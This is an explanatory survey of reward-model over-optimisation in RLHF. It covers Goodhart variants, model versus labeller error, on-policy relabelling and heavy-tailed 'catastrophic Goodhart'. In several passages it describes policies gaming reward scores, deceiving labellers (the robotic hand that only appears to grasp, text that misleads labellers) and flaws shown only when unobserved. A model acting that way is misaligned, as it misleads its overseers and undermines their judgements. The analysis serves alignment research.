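# Goodhart's law in learned reward models and what human relabelling can repair

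## Reward models, human labels and the four Goodhart variants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare the system's outputs and choose the better ones. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any output a score. Training then adjusts the system, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and remains one stage in the training of many language models.

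A reward model's score is an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. When training optimises heavily for it, the score can keep rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A common remedy is on-policy relabelling, in which developers collect fresh human labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Whether this helps depends on whether the reward model mispredicted the labellers' judgements or the labellers misjudged the outputs.

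### From human choices to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the second step, a labeller typically sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Comparison works well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also record the strength of the preference on a scale of up to eight points, though developers have usually reduced this to a simple choice before training. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other, so it may still be incorrect.

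The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and links the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers to the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the labeller chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each choice over all the comparisons. If the reward model puts A two points ahead and the labeller chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the labeller chose B, it is about 2.13, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The formula uses only the differences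 between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, and a reward score has no natural zero.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, still uses this recipe. Its Bradley-Terry reward model is built on an existing language model with 72 billion parameters. The developers trained it for one pass through the preference data, found that longer training did not help, and treated its score as a proxy for response quality.

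The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent cyclic preferences, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers will reproduce those choices. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when human preferences do not fit the formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution of outputs being compared. Two teams could therefore show different outputs to the same labellers, collect unlimited data, and still end up with different reward models.

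### Optimising against the score

In the reinforcement-learning step the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

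The reference model is normally the policy's starting point. KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from it. To estimate it, one samples answers from the policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would almost never give. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

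Lambert shows that the policy that exactly maximises this objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Errors in the score therefore have an exponential effect on the probabilities. With β at 1, an answer scored two points too high becomes about seven times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers. With β at 0.5, it becomes about 55 times as likely as it should be.

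Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the top one. The KL divergence between this procedure and the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Even a very large search therefore stays fairly close to the starting model by this measure.

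In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling in a simulation. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. At any given KL distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Still, it is consistent with how the penalty works, since it limits how far the policy can move towards wrongly scored answers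 but does not correct the scores.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that an observed statistical pattern will usually collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The collapse happens for more than one reason, and neither version explains why.

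Scott Garrabrant proposed four Goodhart mechanisms in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) stated them more formally. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and keeps the states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. The mechanisms often occur together, and researchers disagree about some of the boundaries between them.

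Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, picking the states with the highest measure also picks those with large, favourable errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the coach gets a better team than a random draw would give, but not as good a team as the coach would expect from their heights. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact.

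In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world into states unlike any in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, wind gauges can read too low in winds above their design speed, so a link between measured wind speed and storm damage that held in ordinary weather breaks down in a violent storm. In this case the relationship changes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases where the relationship stays the same but the learned version was too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and extends it far beyond that stretch.

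Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the relationship between a measure and a goal. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, so picking out days with many umbrellas will find plenty of rain, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of intervention: on a common cause of the measure and the goal, on a link in the causal chain between them, or on the measure directly, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. Unlike the regressional and extremal effects, causal Goodhart can occur even when no one is uncertain about how the world works.

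Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. The bounty created that incentive, but an agent may also already have a conflicting goal and exploit the regulator's measure to serve it.

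Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rough rule, that the four variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn that success against the early variants proves little about the rest.

### Model error and labeller error

In RLHF the measure is the reward score, but the goal is two steps away from it. Write V for the target value of an output, meaning how good it really is by the standard the designers care about. Write H for human judgement: the verdict that the labellers give on average, with the time, instructions and tools they actually have. Write R for the reward score. Then

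R − V = (R − H) + (H − V)

The first bracket is model error, the reward model's failure to predict the labellers' judgments. The second is labeller error, the failure of those judgments to match what the designers want. New labels from the same people under the same conditions carry information about H, so they can reduce model error, but they don't change labeller error.

Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 9, the labellers would give it 6, and an expert with unlimited time would give it 4. The score is five points too high, with three points due to model error and two to labeller error. Perfect relabelling would remove only the model error, lowering the score to 6. Now suppose the reward model, the labellers and the expert all give a plainer answer 5. The expert prefers the plainer answer, but the labellers prefer the original. A reward model that predicted the labellers perfectly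 would therefore still push the policy towards the worse answer, even though relabelling had removed most of the error in its score.

The two parts of the error can also cancel out. If the reward model scores an answer 6, the labellers score it 8 and the expert scores it 6, the total error is zero, and successful relabelling would raise it to two points.

The equation holds for any three numbers, because H cancels when the brackets are added, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. A single value of H is a simplification, since labellers choose between outputs rather than score them, they disagree, and their preferences drift over time. Reward scores must also be converted to a common scale before they can be subtracted. An error that is the same for every output does no harm, because only differences between scores affect training. Nobody observes V directly, and the patient expert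 serves as a proxy for it.

Gao and colleagues already distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between those labels and what people intend. They name the absence of the second mismatch from their simulation as its main limitation. Other work uses a single quantity, such as the "proxy gap" between the true objective and the training reward in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). A single quantity is enough to describe over-optimisation, but it doesn't show whether new labels would help.

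Nor does the name of a Goodhart variant. Each of the four can arise in either part of the error, as these illustrations show:

| Variant | As model error (R − H) | As labeller error (H − V) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Chance patterns in a limited set of comparisons inflate some scores | Labellers overlook flaws in some answers, and selection favours those answers |
| Extremal | Answers grow far longer than any in the comparisons, and the learned link between length and quality fails | Answers become too technical for the labellers to check |
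| Causal | Labellers chose long answers for their information, and the reward model credits the length | Labellers themselves take length or a confident tone for quality |
| Adversarial | An agent with its own goal writes text that the reward model scores wrongly but a person would see through | The agent writes text that misleads the labellers |

Two known failures show that whether relabelling helps depends on whether labellers can see the problem. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words or word fragments because a quirk of reward-model training gives these high scores. Any labeller shown such an output would mark it down. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually doing so. The people giving the feedback had already seen and approved this behaviour, and they would give the same answer if asked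 again from the same viewpoint.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that extremal Goodhart would remain a problem even if a system's judgements of value matched a person's perfectly, because human judgement could not be trusted either on proposals that the system had heavily optimised to look good to it. In the terms used here, R would equal H and model error would be zero, but the policy could still go wrong because of H − V alone.

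## How relabelling the current policy's outputs corrects a reward model

A reward model usually learns from outputs that the policy produced before any reinforcement learning, and few of those outputs were very good. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason reward models can diverge from human preferences at high scores. Training moves the policy toward those high scores, and on-policy relabelling adds human comparisons of the outputs it produces there.

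### One round of relabelling

A round has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labellers choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers add these comparisons to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. They retrain the reward model on the whole collection.
5. They train the policy against the new reward model, and the next round begins with the new policy.

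The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version with one new comparison per round. In practice the batches are larger. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several schedules. Their "periodic" schedule collects 25,600 comparisons per round, then retrains both models from their initial parameters on all the comparisons so far. They report that shorter rounds work better, but that retraining from scratch so often takes too much compute. Their "online" schedule instead adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.

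Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that production systems rarely stop after one pass. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, with diminishing gains.

Keeping the old comparisons preserves what the reward model learned about earlier outputs, which the policy might otherwise return to. But it also dilutes the new comparisons, so that after eight rounds of equal size, the latest outputs supply only an eighth of the data.

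### Why accuracy is local

The Bradley-Terry training loss averages the penalties for all comparisons in the data, so common types of comparison affect the loss more than rare ones.

Suppose the reward model scores the worse answer two points above the better one in one type of comparison. Putting the better answer two points ahead instead would lower the loss on each such comparison by 2. If the type makes up 0.1% of the data, this correction lowers the average loss by only 0.002, and training may well leave the mistake in place to get a better fit elsewhere. If the type makes up 30% of the data, the same correction lowers the average loss by 0.6. If the type is absent from the data, the correction doesn't change the loss, and the scores depend on how the network generalises.

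Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) turn this into a general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let θ₁ be the reward-model parameters that fit best on the initial policy's outputs, θ* those that fit best on the current policy's outputs, and L_current the average loss on the current policy's outputs. Then, by definition,

L_current(θ₁) ≥ L_current(θ*)

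The two sides are normally equal only at the first training step, before the policy has changed. More data from the initial policy will not remove the difference, because θ₁ is already the best fit to an unlimited amount of that data. The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match human judgement everywhere. With unlimited data, a perfectly flexible model would fit both sets of outputs.

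A toy problem illustrates the effect. The policy picks a point on a plane, and a network with four hidden units predicts the reward. The network ranked points well near the initial policy. As the policy moved away, the network's accuracy dropped, and the true reward rose and then fell.

Relabelling adds human comparisons of the current policy's outputs to the reward model's training data. Once these make up much of the data, mistakes about those outputs add substantially to the average loss, so training corrects the mistakes. This makes the reward model accurate on those outputs again, but further policy training changes what the policy produces.

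The decline is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward against an answer key on all 25,600 outputs a small language model produced during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. This was a favourable case, because the run was short and the answers were either right or wrong.

High accuracy on the current outputs also does not guarantee accuracy on other outputs. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a world with a finite number of states, each of which people value between 0 and 1, and an agent whose values may differ from theirs on at most a fraction β of the states. The agent's values count as catastrophic if, as its power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value falls to the lowest level available. Provided that people do not value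 all states equally and value none at 1, this limit on disagreement allows catastrophic values exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means that disagreement on a single state can be enough.

One example is a railway junction with four settings. The agent agrees with people about three of them, but it gives the fourth, in which two trains crash, a value of 1 where people give it 0, so it steers towards the crash. This single disagreement is enough only if people regard no state as perfect. Otherwise, the agent must also undervalue every perfect state. The theorem shows that such an agent can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

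### Reweighting old labels

Because new labels cost time and money, Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more out of the old ones. Their method, importance weighting, multiplies each old comparison's loss by

w = [π_current(A) / π_initial(A)] × [π_current(B) / π_initial(B)]

where A and B are the two answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write each answer, the comparison counts nine times. On average, the weighted loss on the old data equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's data.

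Weighting the comparisons makes the result less stable, because a few of them can dominate it. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the extra loss, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. One of its two terms shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold larger maximum weight in that term takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

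They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests, with a gold reward model in place of human labellers. They retrained the learned reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, to keep training near outputs on which the new reward model should be accurate. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's output to a reference answer.

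| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied and judged the comparisons instead, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

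It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. In a separate single-run test on summaries, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the full method's gain over standard training.

Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights heavily in every language experiment for stability. Under their main settings, no comparison could count more than about 0.2% above its normal weight, and one that had become a million times less likely still kept almost 99% of its normal weight. Neither ablation retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. In the toy problem, which used the full weights, the method came close to the best possible policy in three stages.

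Even at full strength, reweighting cannot make up for comparisons that are missing from the dataset. In theory, it requires only that the initial policy could have written every output that the current policy writes, and language models meet this condition because they give every string of text some probability. But a finite dataset can still miss rare outputs. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs of answers, so if the initial policy wrote a kind of answer once in ten million attempts, the expected number in their dataset would be about 0.06. If the current policy now writes such answers often, fresh samples from it will soon include them.

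The same limit applies to methods that update the reward model on the policy's new outputs using the reward model's own scores, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does, because those scores contain no new information about human judgement.

Fresh outputs are not always the best training data, however. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Answers from a different model sometimes improved the policy more than its own answers did. The paper concludes that the diversity and quality of the answers matter as well as distribution shift. Because the experiment had no reward model, it is only indirect evidence about relabelling, but labellers will have little to choose between if a policy's answers all look alike.

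### How many outputs labellers need to see

Suppose labellers examine 2,000 outputs of the current policy. A flaw present in 1% of outputs should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it never appears is about two in a billion. A flaw present in one output in 100,000 has a 98% chance of not appearing at all. The labellers would need to examine about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

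Policy training can make a rare flaw common. Suppose the reward model scores flawed answers five points too high and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5. At the exact optimum of the training objective, the ratio of flawed answers to correctly scored ones rises by a factor of about 22,000. A flaw that began in one output in 100,000 would then appear in about 18% of outputs, or about 360 of the next 2,000 labelled. Labellers can easily find a flaw that common, but only after the policy has learned to exploit it.

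Flaws tied to rare prompts do not grow in this way. If only one prompt in 100,000 triggers a flaw, the flaw can appear in at most one output in 100,000, even if the policy answers that prompt badly every time. A serious mistake about an unusual medical question could therefore survive many rounds of relabelling.

Targeted sampling collects labels for the comparisons likely to be most informative. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks, each with different random starting weights, to a reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote sixteen answers, and the labeller received the pair on which the networks' predictions of the human choice varied most. In one example, the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment. The method picked a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral", rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a comparison that would have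 taught the reward model almost nothing.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, relabelling the current policy's outputs matched ordinary RLHF that used 200,000 comparisons of the initial policy's outputs. The tenfold reduction also came from continually updating both the policy and the reward model, and from a change to the training rule that kept online training from collapsing. A larger reward model supplied the labels and also scored the final policies, so the experiment measured progress only on model error. The thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

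Targeting does less for very rare flaws. The method generates 16,000 outputs and chooses 2,000 of them for labelling, so a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 outputs would appear only 0.16 times on average. The method also relies on disagreement between the networks, so it is unlikely to select a flawed answer that all 100 confidently overrate. Asghari and colleagues choose among answers to prompts they already have and leave the choice of prompts to future work, but that choice matters most for flaws that only unusual prompts trigger.

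### Proxies that omit something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when repeated human correction can be guaranteed to help. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which both start at 2, while diversity and well-being both start at about 6.8, so utility starts at 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises until it reaches 20, when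 all four attributes are at 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two fall to zero. The proxy is then at its maximum, but utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

Their Theorem 2 gives the general conditions for such a loss. Roughly, changing the state of the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any chosen level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

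The person can then inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee any gain, because before the first inspection the robot could gain a tiny amount on the proxy while destroying a huge amount of something the proxy omits. The best the person can guarantee with such a robot is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

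Theorem 3 adds conditions under which the person does gain. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy gain requires. The proxy must contain the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state, and must value them as the person does while the others stay fixed. An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility rises when a little more of the limited resource goes to it. The utility and resource functions must also be smooth, with returns that do not increase. Under these conditions, every efficient gain on the proxy within some region around the current state is also a gain in utility.

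Small changes improve utility because the robot moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated updates. Each step improves utility if the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the region until the next inspection. The guarantee lasts until the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as the least sensitive one in the proxy. In the recommendation example, this happens when all four attributes equal 5, which is also the best possible state.

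In general, the theorem does not give the size of the improvement. To guarantee the best possible outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot leave omitted attributes unchanged and that the proxy at each step be built from the most and least sensitive attributes.

A NeurIPS reviewer found the results correct and intuitive but questioned the assumption that utility always rises with every attribute. Cross and colleagues report an objection from Neth, author of *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), that the model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still combine them too simply. This matters for reward models, which may respond to every quality people care about but weigh some of them wrongly.

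The theorem also assumes that the person knows what matters most in the current state, which in RLHF means that labellers make no errors. The theorem's limit on speed does carry over to RLHF, so the policy should not leave the region where the reward model is accurate before new labels arrive.

Experiments have not settled how often to retrain the reward model. Asghari and colleagues favour short rounds, but Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they retrained after 100,000 samples than after 50,000 or 25,000. Each retraining also reset the network that predicts rewards during policy training, which left it inaccurate for a while, and they suspect this explains the result.

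### Conditions for repair

New labels on the current policy's outputs can repair a flaw in the reward model under four conditions.

1. The flaw appears in the sample. A rare flaw may not, and neither may one that the policy shows only when nobody is labelling.

2. People judge it correctly in the time they have and with the tools they have. If they prefer the flawed answer, more labels make the reward model better at predicting that mistake.

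3. The comparison isolates it. If 1% of outputs have the flaw, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs will contain one flawed and one sound answer. The number is the same if 99% have it, and zero if all do. Pairing current outputs with those of an earlier policy restores the contrast. The two answers should also be similar in other respects, or the reward model may attribute the choice to length or tone.

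4. The reward model can represent the correction. A network that is too small may fix its scores on the new outputs only by getting older ones wrong, and the policy can then move back towards those.

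## Regressional Goodhart and selection for error in the reward score

Random errors in the reward score are enough to cause regressional Goodhart, even if the reward model has no flaw that a labeller could point to. This happens because selecting for a high score also selects for outputs that the reward model happens to overrate.

### What a high score is worth

Suppose the score R equals the target value V plus an error Z that is independent of V, and that across the policy's outputs both V and Z follow normal distributions with mean zero. The average target value of outputs that score r is then

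E[V | R = r] = r × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

For normal variables, the best prediction of V from R is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and R divided by the variance of R. Because Z is independent of V, the covariance is Var(V) and the variance of R is Var(V) + Var(Z).

If the target value has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.8. An output with a score of 3 is worth 2.4 on average, and the other 0.6 is error. If model error accounts for 0.20 of the error variance and labeller error for 0.05, and the two are independent, perfect relabelling removes the 0.20. An output that scores 3 under the new reward model is then worth 3 / 1.05, or about 2.86, on average, and more labels from the same people will not raise that figure.

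This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of relabelling, because scores of 3 become rarer once the scores contain less error. With best-of-100 sampling, the chosen output is worth about 2.24 before relabelling and 2.45 after it, and an error-free score would give 2.51. Relabelling therefore recovers about three-quarters of the loss caused by error.

### Why this kind of error cannot explain a fall

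Gao and colleagues give the same formula, with the gold score in place of V. They prove it for the case where the gold score and the error are independent and normally distributed, and show that it holds approximately if the error instead stays within a narrow range. Under these assumptions, the expected gold score keeps rising as the reward score rises, but by less.

In their experiments, the gold score rose and then fell. They conclude that either the error had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart was involved, and they think extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible.

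"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports regressional Goodhart in the early part of its curves. For best-of-n sampling, it fits the gold score with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α is the initial slope, before the β term pulls the curve down. The reward score rises roughly linearly with d, and the paper interprets the difference between the reward score's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

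The normal model shows why this reading is reasonable. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n, so the reward score and the target value both rise almost linearly with d. In the example above, the target value would rise 0.8 times as fast as the score. The reading is still rough, because a straight line fitted the reward scores poorly and Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much the same in their data.

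They also calculate the effect of repeated rounds of relabelling and find that the loss captured by α doesn't change. But the calculation assumes that α stays constant from round to round, so it cannot show that relabelling is useless against regressional Goodhart. New labels should reduce any error that comes from having too few comparisons. The same paper reports that larger datasets gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation.

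### Which errors more labels reduce

"Noise" in the formula means error that varies from one output to another. It can come from randomness in individual labels, the limited number of comparisons, or people's consistent mistakes. More labels help with some of these more than others.

Random label noise is variation in people's choices. People disagree with each other, and the same person may choose differently on another day. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual rate of agreement between labellers at 60–75%. This noise averages out over many labels. If 70% of labellers prefer answer A, a single label will favour B 30% of the time, but the majority of eleven independent labels will favour B only about 8% of the time. Even if a random quarter of all labels were reversed, enough labels would preserve the ranking, because an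 answer that everyone prefers would still win 75% of its comparisons.

Finite-sample error arises because the reward model learns from only some of the possible comparisons. It exists even when the labels are perfectly consistent. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, yet reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that point, every model improved with more data. Four passes through the same comparisons did no better than one, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons did much better.

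A common rule of thumb is that the variance of this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels. If all the model error in the example were of this kind, four times as many labels would cut its variance from 0.20 to 0.05 and raise the worth of an output scoring 3 from 2.40 to 2.73. A hundred times as many would raise that worth to 2.85.

Collecting more labels does not reduce stable labeller error, such as most labellers overlooking an invented reference. It does dilute one labeller's personal taste, but only if the new labels come from other people.

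### Why selecting again brings error back

In the example, labelling a random sample of outputs would reveal no average shortfall, since the errors average zero, but labelling the selected outputs would reveal most of it. Labellers would rate outputs that score 3 at about 2.52 on average, which reveals 0.48 of the 0.6-point shortfall. The remaining 0.12 is labeller error, because selecting for a high score also selects for outputs that labellers overrate. Since labellers compare outputs rather than score them, the shortfall shows up only if they compare selected outputs with ordinary ones.

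Retraining lowers the scores of the overrated outputs, but the new scores also contain errors, and policy training then selects for those. Suppose one round of retraining halves the variance of the model error to 0.10. Outputs that score 3 under the new reward model are worth 2.61 on average, and labellers would rate them at 2.74. The scores again exceed human judgement, this time by 0.26 and on different outputs.

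Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on this effect. If a developer scores K answers to a prompt and keeps the best, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v log K)

apart from any error common to all the answers to that prompt. Here v is the variance of the error if the error is normal. For other errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, a related constant takes its place. Halving v and squaring K cancel out, so a developer who halves the error variance by relabelling and then searches 256 answers instead of 16 ends up with the same limit as before.

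The result also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors remain as well behaved at each step. Afrin and Shihab do not extend it to training that changes the policy and the evaluator together, where that condition can fail.

### Heavy-tailed error

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, an error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws such as 1/x³ are the standard example.

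The difference matters most under strict selection. Suppose one output is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and a developer keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The table shows how many times more likely the better output is to pass.

| Threshold | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Power-law error, chance of exceeding x proportional to x^(−2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 1.3 |
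| 100 | about 10⁴³ | 1.03 |

With normally distributed error, an extra point of real quality raises an output's chance of passing by a larger factor as the threshold rises. With power-law error, the extra point soon makes almost no difference, because any output needs an enormous error to pass and one point barely changes how large that error must be.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse error that is independent of the goal. They examine how score and goal correlate among the highest-scoring outputs as selection becomes stricter. They use the term weak Goodhart's law when the correlation drops to around zero, making further selection useless, and strong Goodhart's law when it becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

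| Target value | Independent error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls to zero very slowly, and target value keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero, and target value levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative, and target value rises, then falls back to its unselected average |
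| Power law | Power law | Correlation approaches 1 if target value has the heavier tail, and turns negative if the error has a heavier one |

Independent error with a heavy enough tail can therefore produce a rise and fall by itself. In the uniform case, though, the fall ends at the level random choice would give.

Selection can do much more harm when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selection drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. This happens because the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors and so supply most of the extreme scores.

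Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two further cases without independence. In one, target value and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the slope becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(Z) + 2c)

In the earlier example, a covariance of 0.1 between target value and error lowers the average target value of an output scoring 3 from 2.40 to 2.28, and a covariance of −0.1 raises it to 2.57. Under the assumption that target value varies more than the error, dependence between them does not by itself make average target value fall as the score rises.

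In their other case, the target value is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest where the target value is low. Selection then drives the target value to zero, its minimum. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore does not guarantee safety when large errors occur on bad outputs.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also define the terms differently. They use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum and "weak" when it stays below some level short of its maximum. They call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the score vanishes.

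### KL penalties and catastrophic Goodhart

Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the shape of the error's tail. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(R/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If R = V + Z, then e^(R/β) equals e^(V/β) × e^(Z/β). When the error Z is independent of the target value V, the policy moves towards high target value exactly as it would if the score had no error, and separately moves towards high error.

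With the variances used above and β at 0.5, the average score is 2.5 and the average target value is 2. A perfect score would give the same average target value at a KL divergence of 2 instead of 2.5, so the noise increases drift without reducing quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If target value and error are independent and light-tailed, and target value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's target value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

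Heavy-tailed error removes this protection. Suppose the starting model's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the starting model, except that one output in 100 scores above 1,000. Its average reward is about 15 points higher, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.15. If instead one output in 100,000 scores above 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

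If the extreme outputs become rarer and more extreme, the average reward can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If target value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy almost always does what the starting model did. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for unlimited reward with no more target value than at the start. They show that the result applies to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

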